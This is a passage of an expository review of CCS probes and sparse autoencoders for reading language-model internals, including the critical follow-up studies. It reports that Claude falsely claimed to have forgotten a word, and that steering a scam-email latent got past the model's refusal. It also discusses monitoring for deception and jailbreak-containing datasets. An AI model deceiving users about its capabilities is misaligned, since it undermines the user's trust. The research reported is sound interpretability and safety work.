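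A subtler version of the test did not state Alice's opinion of the text in question. In the worked examples, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers for those texts but did well on the rest, so they had not failed altogether. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers, and the instruction-trained T5 was unaffected. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on any of the three models they tried.

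In another experiment, the DeepMind team built a set of statements in which a political stance went along with mistaken beliefs. They expected CCS to discover the beliefs of people who held that stance, but the probes were inaccurate and inconsistent. The team listed several possible reasons, including a bug, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and a mistaken hypothesis, though they still thought the hypothesis was probably correct.

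CCS often finds whatever feature is most prominent, and this result held up on several models from different developers. The evidence that it finds the beliefs of simulated people is much weaker. A matching word could explain the result of one test, another team couldn't reproduce a second, and a third failed.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, varied the strength of the distraction. They had each method use Llama 3.1 to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt reported that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by no more than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by no more than two. They also tested the methods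 on statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the answers from CCS and nearly every other method matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

### Prompts and balanced labels

All of these tests added a distraction to the data. Farquhar and colleagues also compared prompts that a researcher might choose in good faith, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One prompt asked whether an answer was true. Another added instructions to interpret the question literally, research it carefully and avoid popular myths. A third gave the same instructions to a fictional Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were more accurate with either set of instructions than with the plain question. The differences were less consistent on the other models.

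Laurito and colleagues ran the same comparison on Mistral-7B with a similar set of true and false claims:

| Prompt | Supervised probe | PCA | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 81% | 66% | 66% |
| Literal instructions | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Professor Smith | 81% | 79% | 76% |

The supervised probe did equally well with every prompt, so the activations apparently contained a similar amount of accessible information about truth each time. The instructions seem to have made that information more prominent. Researchers can use known answers to pick the best prompt, but not when they apply CCS to questions that nobody can answer.

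Roger had seen similar sensitivity to the last words of the text. Adding "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on GPT-J's final layer, although a supervised probe on the same activations was unaffected. CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier, perhaps because the final layer mostly holds information for predicting the next word. UnifiedQA did not have this problem.

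The original experiments also relied on labels. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often, which requires knowing the correct answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* argues that the method may therefore not be truly unsupervised, and shows that unbalanced training data can stop it from working.

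The reason lies in the normalisation step, which subtracts each group's average to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". If the correct answer to every training question is yes, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between true and false. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when all the maths solutions in the training set were correct. When all of them were incorrect, however, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better, which the researchers had not expected and which this explanation can't account for. Imbalance matters in practice because many safety tasks involve looking for something rare, such as a few malicious commands among thousands of harmless ones.

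### What survived the tests

Contrast pairs still have value despite these results. They turn a vague search for truth into a comparison between two nearly identical texts, and even PCA, with no special loss function, can then often separate true answers from false ones. Farquhar and colleagues rejected the claim that CCS discovers knowledge, but thought that activations from contrast pairs might still be useful for studying what goes on inside a model.

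The finding that one probe can work across many subjects also held up. Burns and colleagues trained a single CCS probe on all ten datasets, and it averaged 71.5% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for separate probes. Roger found that sharing a probe reduced accuracy little or not at all on the datasets that UnifiedQA and GPT-J could handle. Reviews, news topics and common-sense questions therefore share some feature that separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and CCS can find it if no other feature is more prominent.

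Roger and Burns agreed that nobody knew whether that shared feature was what the model believed.

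## Sparse autoencoders: how they work and why the first results impressed

Contrast-consistent search was designed to find one property of a text, but it often found a more prominent one instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works without labels, but it is meant to list every concept that a network represents in one of its layers. It rebuilds the layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. If the list were complete and readable, a researcher worried about deception could look up the entries for lying instead of relying on a probe that might have found the wrong feature.

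Three papers published between September 2023 and May 2024 extended the method from very small language models to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron in a neural network often responds to unrelated inputs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make it hard to interpret a network in the simplest way, which is to take one neuron at a time and look for what the texts that activate it have in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

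One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across many neurons) and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, in which one active concept makes others look slightly active. If most concepts are absent from most texts, they seldom interfere, and the benefit of the extra storage outweighs the interference.

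*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that tiny networks can store more features than they have dimensions when those features are often absent. In one experiment, networks had two dimensions in which to store five features. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The paper added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

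Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a network that has one on-or-off neuron and reads four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron detects only the first kind, the network can give the correct next word a probability of 1 for that kind, but only ⅓ for the other three. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron detects the first two kinds together, the network can always give the correct word a probability of ½, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that detects two kinds of text. The team instead turned to decomposing the activations of trained networks.

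### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler network. Researchers run a language model over a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to reproduce them, without changing the language model.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, one for each latent. Latents are the entries in the SAE's dictionary, and the papers usually call them features. The value of latent i is

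fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Each latent thus resembles a linear probe, except that nobody tells it what to detect. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its latent's value, and a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise the average of

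L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total value of the latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Each direction has a length of 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

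Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three concepts in directions evenly spaced around a circle: Korean text at (1, 0), DNA sequences at (−0.5, 0.87) and legal language at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose also that the SAE has learned all three directions and uses the same numbers as its encoder weights, with no constants.

| Concepts in the text, each at strength 2 | Activations | Korean latent | DNA latent | Legal latent | Rebuilt activations |
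|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| DNA | (−1, 1.73) | 0 | 2 | 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Legal | (−1, −1.73) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (−1, −1.73) |
| Korean and DNA | (1, 1.73) | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

For the DNA text, the three weighted sums are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The first neuron's activation is −1 for both DNA and legal text, so it doesn't distinguish them, but the latents do. The concepts have to be rare because, as the last two rows show, the SAE underestimates both when two occur together, and when all three do, they cancel out in the activations.

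The sparsity penalty steers the SAE towards these directions. A dictionary that followed the neurons, with one latent for each neuron's positive values and one for its negative values, could also rebuild the DNA text perfectly. It would need two latents with values of 1 and 1.73, which add up to 2.73, while the dictionary with the DNA latent needs only that latent, with a value of 2. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.273 for the neuron dictionary and 0.2 for the one with the DNA latent.

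But the loss favors short descriptions, which need not match human concepts. If Korean text and DNA always appeared together, the loss would be lower with one latent for the combination, at a value of 2, than with two separate latents at 2 each. The penalty also makes the values slightly too low. For the Korean text, the loss is (2 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest when f is 1.95, not the true strength of 2.

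### How a latent gets its name

Training gives each latent a number but no description. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) described theirs with an automated procedure from OpenAI. They ran the language model on 50,000 short fragments of web text and picked out the 20 that activated a given latent most. They gave GPT-4 five of these fragments, with the latent's value at each word or part of a word, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on ten other fragments, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. The correlation between the predicted and actual values was the latent's interpretability score.

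The paper lists the first five latents from one layer. A latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A description can therefore sound sensible and still predict very little.

Researchers can also change a latent's value while the model runs and see how this affects the output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes top-activating inputs and interventions as the two ways to interpret latents.

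### The first results, in small models

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. On average, their latents scored higher than neurons and several other kinds of direction, though the advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer. Some latents had effects that matched their names. For example, removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as in "let's".

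In a larger test, the model had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers ran the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, recorded the latents, and copied some of their values into the original run. Changing relatively few latents moved the model's predictions towards those for the Vanessa sentence.

The SAEs also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word or word fragment, so the rise is like going from 25 equally likely options to 40. The researchers still hoped the work was a step towards enumerative safety, which they called an "ambitious dream". Enumerative safety would mean explaining a model's computations through a complete list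 of its features, and so guaranteeing that it would not do dangerous things such as deceive people.

A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a much more detailed study of a simpler model, which had one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of several sizes on eight billion samples of its activations and focused on one with 4,096 latents. One of these latents responded to Arabic script, and no single neuron responded similarly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the places where the latent was active and 98% of those where it was strongly active.

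The researchers trusted human judgement most as a measure of interpretability, so one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at weak activations as well as strong ones, because a polysemantic neuron can appear to have one meaning if the rater sees only its strongest examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't guess what the neuron represented. Ratings from one member of the research team are weak evidence for a general claim, but automated ratings by Claude also favoured the latents.

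The team ran two checks on whether the latents reflected something the model had learned. They trained a second model from a different random start, and the typical latent had a close counterpart in the second model, with a median correlation of 0.72. They also shuffled the first model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single word or fragment, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

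SAEs seemed promising partly because they could find distinctions that researchers hadn't thought to look for and so wouldn't have trained a probe to find. An especially good example involves base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. An SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, and the SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes into ordinary text.

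When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the one-layer model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides. A much larger SAE raised this to 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into such figures, since each further gain might take more latents than the last. They also wrote that they had studied the Arabic latent and a few others closely because those were easy to analyse, and that without a systematic way to recognise good latents they were to some extent "wandering in the dark".

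Anthropic was more confident in its announcement. It hoped the work would eventually let it "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside", and said it felt for the first time that "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". The word "next" leaves open the possibility of scientific obstacles later. The paper made a similar point about engineering, but added that even if SAEs worked perfectly, researchers would still face the problem of turning millions of small findings into an understanding of the whole model.

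### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

These papers excited researchers who study network internals. A common worry was that the method would fail on large models or cost too much. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, partly addressed this worry by training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a time, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The loss also fell predictably as the team used more computing power, which suggested that further scaling would help.

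Many latents were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Another responded to many kinds of error in several programming languages, but not to a spelling mistake in ordinary prose. The researchers found that Claude invented an error message for working code when they raised this latent's value, and gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault when they lowered it.

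Fixing the bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours in the same week. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The company called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The intervention did set only one latent, but the bridge came up in answers to most questions.

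The most interesting latents for safety were those for deception, power-seeking, flattery, biological weapons and hidden weaknesses in code. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A language model can't do this on request, but Claude claimed that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised this latent to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. Raising a latent for scam emails made Claude write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

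Anthropic announced "a significant advance in understanding the inner workings of AI models" and the first detailed look inside a modern production model. It suggested that the techniques might one day help monitor AI systems for deceiving their users, steer them towards better behaviour, remove dangerous subjects, and provide a "test set for safety" to find problems that remain after ordinary training. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that AI programs might some day be much easier to understand and control.

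The company also argued that latents are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world, because changing a latent changes the model's behaviour to match. The experiments show only that a latent's direction can cause the behaviour when pushed to several times its usual maximum, not that it plays the same part at normal values. Templeton and colleagues also noted that a latent's effects might differ from what its activating texts suggest, though they had seen no evidence of this.

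### The authors' own caveats

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seemed plausibly useful. A latent for deception didn't mean that Claude was deceptive, since any model trained on enough fiction needs some way to represent betrayal. The researchers had not rigorously compared their latents with other ways of steering a model. Anthropic likewise said in its announcement that it still had to show that these latents could improve safety.

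The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion words or word fragments would take an SAE with around a billion working latents. Making the SAE larger also had drawbacks, as 65% of the latents in the largest one were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million words or fragments. The researchers thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of latents, and that getting one with their current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

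This list casts doubt on the idea that the remaining work was mostly engineering. The prediction had come true in a narrow sense, because the team had scaled the method from a one-layer model to a commercial one in under eight months. But they now described some of the remaining problems as fundamental and requiring new research. For instance, they believed that large models spread many concepts across several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer can't capture them properly. They also had no agreed way to tell whether an SAE had succeeded.

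### What counted as progress

Researchers had no independent record of a model's concepts, so they relied on three kinds of measure. Reconstruction measured how closely the SAE's output matched the original activations, or how much of the model's performance remained when that output replaced them. Sparsity measured how few latents were active at once. Interpretability ratings measured how well a person or another model could explain what a latent responded to.

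Making the latents sparser makes the reconstruction less accurate, and no experiment identified the right balance. Cunningham and colleagues varied λ and found a smooth trade-off with no obvious best point, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up the activations. Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their numerical measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why.

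The ratings mostly tested specificity, or whether the concept is present when the latent is active. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, rated about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked latents and judged that the strongest activations fit their descriptions very well. The promised safety uses, such as monitoring a model for deception, also require sensitivity, meaning that the latent is active whenever the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues had measured sensitivity for a few latents and found that the one for Arabic script regularly missed a common prefix, which a different latent picked up. Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was hard to measure at scale. They did a basic check that the bridge latent responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, but ran no such check on the latents for deception.

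## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues left open whether their latents were any better than simpler ways of detecting or steering the same concepts. Other researchers soon compared them and found that the simpler methods usually did better. Researchers also studied whether latents reflect what a model has learned, and found that the usual measures of an SAE's quality often don't show whether they do.

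### Probing on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on probing because probing has practical uses and a clear score. They collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Their main experiments used activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and they repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

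The researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to help. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights, and when examples are few or badly labelled, many wrong settings fit them. If an SAE already has latents for the relevant concepts, a probe needs only a handful of weights, so fewer wrong settings fit the data. An SAE also loses some information, so the researchers expected no benefit when good data were plentiful. They looked for a benefit in four harder conditions: scarce data, unbalanced data, corrupted labels, and test texts that differed in kind from the training texts.

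To build an SAE probe, they averaged each latent's activation over the "yes" texts and over the "no" texts, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most, and trained a logistic regression on those. Logistic regression is the kind of linear probe used in the film-review example. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, so guessing scores 0.5.

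With dozens of SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baselines on any given test by luck. The researchers therefore selected the method that did best on held-back validation data and measured its test score, both with and without SAE probes among the options. Validation scores predict test scores poorly when the labels are corrupted or the test texts are of a different kind, so in those two conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

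| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Corrupted labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
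| Out-of-distribution tests | Language, names or difficulty, on 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

SAE probes scored below logistic regression in every condition when averaged across the datasets. One out-of-distribution task, detecting whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room", shows how they could fail. One latent, which an automated description linked to mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase and was weaker in all the other languages they tried than in English. Its description was accurate for the texts it was based on but did not include this limit.

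These results show that the SAEs of the time did not generally improve probing, at least at the layer tested. The choice of layer may have hurt the SAEs, because the researchers picked the one where the baselines did best. A concept that a few latents capture at another layer may be spread over hundreds at this one, and a probe limited to 16 latents can't combine hundreds of weak signals as a probe on raw activations can. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Moreover, probing starts with a known concept and labelled examples, whereas SAEs were meant mainly to find concepts nobody had thought to look for.

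### Early successes that disappeared

Several experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues at first favoured SAEs. The clearest case followed a 2024 Anthropic report in which SAE probes slightly outperformed a baseline. Those probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last word or word fragment. When they switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

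But the baselines still used only the end of the text, while the SAE probes used all of it. The Anthropic report's baseline used the highest value of each raw activation across the text, which works badly, probably because single neurons seldom represent single concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a baseline that learns which parts of a text to weight most heavily. The SAE probes' share of wins then fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent success had come from using the whole text when the baselines did not.

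Another early success came from a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent responded to ungrammatical text, and its output often differed from the labels. Many of the sentences where they differed really were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels in a sample of 1,000. The researchers later found that ordinary logistic regression, trained on the same faulty labels, also identified mislabelled sentences. The SAE kept part of its advantage, because the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences.

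A third dataset mixed human writing with text from ChatGPT. A latent that mostly responded to punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, which led the team to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could have learned this without an SAE, because the logistic regression probe was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The SAE's remaining advantage was convenience, since public websites already have descriptions of its latents.

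### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had released Gemma Scope, the SAE collection that Kantamneni and colleagues used on Gemma. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the team's own test, which was closer to a real safety task. It used a probe to detect whether someone was asking a chatbot for something harmful.

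The team trained the probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Others had been made harmless, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. The out-of-distribution test used requests from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmful requests harmless, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals. The team expected a probe with only a few latents to do well on this test because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

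SAE probes generalized worse than a linear probe on the raw activations, which had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the new kinds of request. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fitted the training data and handled similar requests well, but were distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

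Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost information about harmful intent. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction instead of the original activations, the AUC fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The SAEs had also helped the team improve the data used for the linear probe. One of the latents that best separated the first version of the data seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless requests contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the linear probe would presumably have learned these differences and generalised less well.

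The DeepMind team decided to deprioritise fundamental SAE research for now and explore other directions. Smith and colleagues described their probing results as disheartening but not enough to justify the change on their own. They also cited the lack of convincing successes after so much work and negative results from elsewhere, including the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Two of the DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, co-wrote that study, so the two results are less independent than they look. However, the team had good reason to want its own tool to work, which makes its negative findings more credible.

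The researchers still planned to use SAEs, especially to explore puzzling behaviour, but thought the field was "somewhat over invested" in them. They also became less sure what their test had measured. "Harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. The experiment gives a strong reason to monitor requests with a linear probe instead of these SAEs, but it can't show whether the SAEs missed a concept the model had or the model had no such concept.

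### Steering and detection in AxBench

SAEs had attracted public attention when Anthropic used one to steer Claude to repeatedly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. It also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text.

One of the simplest methods is the difference in means. It takes the average activations for texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't:

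w = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (4, 1) for texts about baseball and (1, 2) for other texts. Then w, the difference between these averages, is (3, −1). To detect baseball, the method uses w as the weights of a linear probe, so a text with activations of (5, 1) scores 14 and one with (1, 3) scores 0. To steer the model towards baseball, it adds a multiple of w to the activations. The method needs labelled examples, and Wu and colleagues had a language model write or gather 144 for each concept.

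For steering, another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A fluent answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

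| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

In AxBench, prompting the model to include a concept steered it far better than using either an SAE or a difference in means. The difference in means beat the SAE on roughly 60% of concepts, but both methods scored low. These results are therefore nearly as discouraging for adding directions to activations in general as they are for SAEs.

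The concepts in the detection test came from descriptions of the SAEs' own latents, which ought to have favoured the SAEs. But an automated system wrote those descriptions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to focus on individual words and miss more abstract patterns. When they used the labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, the SAEs' detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the original deficit came from bad descriptions rather than the lack of a suitable latent. Counting words in the text scored 0.914, which shows that a method could do well on the task without looking inside the model.

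A better choice of latents didn't improve steering in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that a different selection method does. They matched latents to users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept only latents that seemed likely to affect the model's output, took the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Steering with these latents scored nearly as high as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, but lower than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting is a hard standard to meet, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

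This result shows that SAEs contain better steering directions than those identified in AxBench. It does not show that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user asks for, because the researchers kept only the concepts that matched well. The method also depends on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Latents with unexpected gaps

The French "living room" was a false negative, meaning the concept was present but the latent did not activate. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that SAE training itself produces such gaps. They studied words' first letters because the right answer is always known. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent activated on most words starting with S but not on "short", which instead activated a different latent specific to that word.

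The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), each at strength 1. Because "short" starts with S, its activations are (1, 1), while those of another word starting with S are (1, 0). An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs "short" perfectly by setting both latents to 1. If the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2.

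The SAE can lower the penalty by turning the second latent's direction to (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two. A value of 1.41 on this latent then reconstructs "short" by itself, with a penalty of only 0.141. The first latent has to be zero on "short", which it is if its encoder weights are 1 and −1, since 1 − 1 = 0. It still has a value of 1 for other S-words. Both versions reconstruct perfectly, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, in which the first latent misses "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one concept always comes with a more general one.

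Experiments showed that the same thing was happening in the real model. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. This effect was no longer significant when the part of the latent pointing in the "starts with S" direction was removed first.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds that other groups had published, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. No SAE matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. The worry for safety is that a latent for deception could respond to most examples but not to a particular kind of deception that has its own latent. Looking at the texts that activate the general latent would never reveal the gap. The experiments covered only spelling, so they don't show how often this happens with abstract concepts. Absorption may also be fixable, since Smith and colleagues thought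 that Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design with a modified loss, had made substantial progress on it.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights. If an SAE recovered the model's own list of concepts, these weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights and paired up the most similar latents. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

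By this standard, two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of each run's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so any single SAE misses concepts that another run would find.

Bricken and colleagues had reported much better agreement in 2023, and the type of SAE probably explains some of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Smaller dictionaries also agreed more than larger ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. This is a serious problem for enumerative safety,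 which needs the complete list, but a much smaller one for someone who wants a few informative latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested how much the unstable latents matter. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the runs or hardly any. The reconstruction and the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. Removing unstable latents barely affected either, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for their being active less often.

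Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. But each run divided the region differently, as two maps of one field might use grids turned at different angles. This makes the disagreement between runs less alarming, but it also means that the name of an unstable latent reflects one of many possible ways to divide the region.

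### Random networks and random directions

A more basic test is whether an SAE produces meaningful latents for a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had run a version of this test on their one-layer model, and the trained model did clearly better than the untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored automated descriptions of the latents much as Cunningham and colleagues had.

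In the smallest models, the descriptions worked better for the trained network than for the random ones, but in the larger models the random networks' latents scored about as well. Their reconstruction scores were often similar too. A control that fed the network fresh random noise for every word scored close to chance, so the scoring method can give low scores.

One possible reason is that text is already a sparse mixture before any network processes it. If an input x combines a few active items z through a matrix D, so that x = Dz, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few items active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues tested this idea only in toy models and did not establish the cause.

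Latents from random networks mostly responded to one word or word fragment, even in late layers, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. The study undermines the use of a high average interpretability score as evidence that latents reflect learned computation. But because the latents differed, it doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and its authors explicitly reject that reading.

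In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the latents' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. The researchers compared both versions with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

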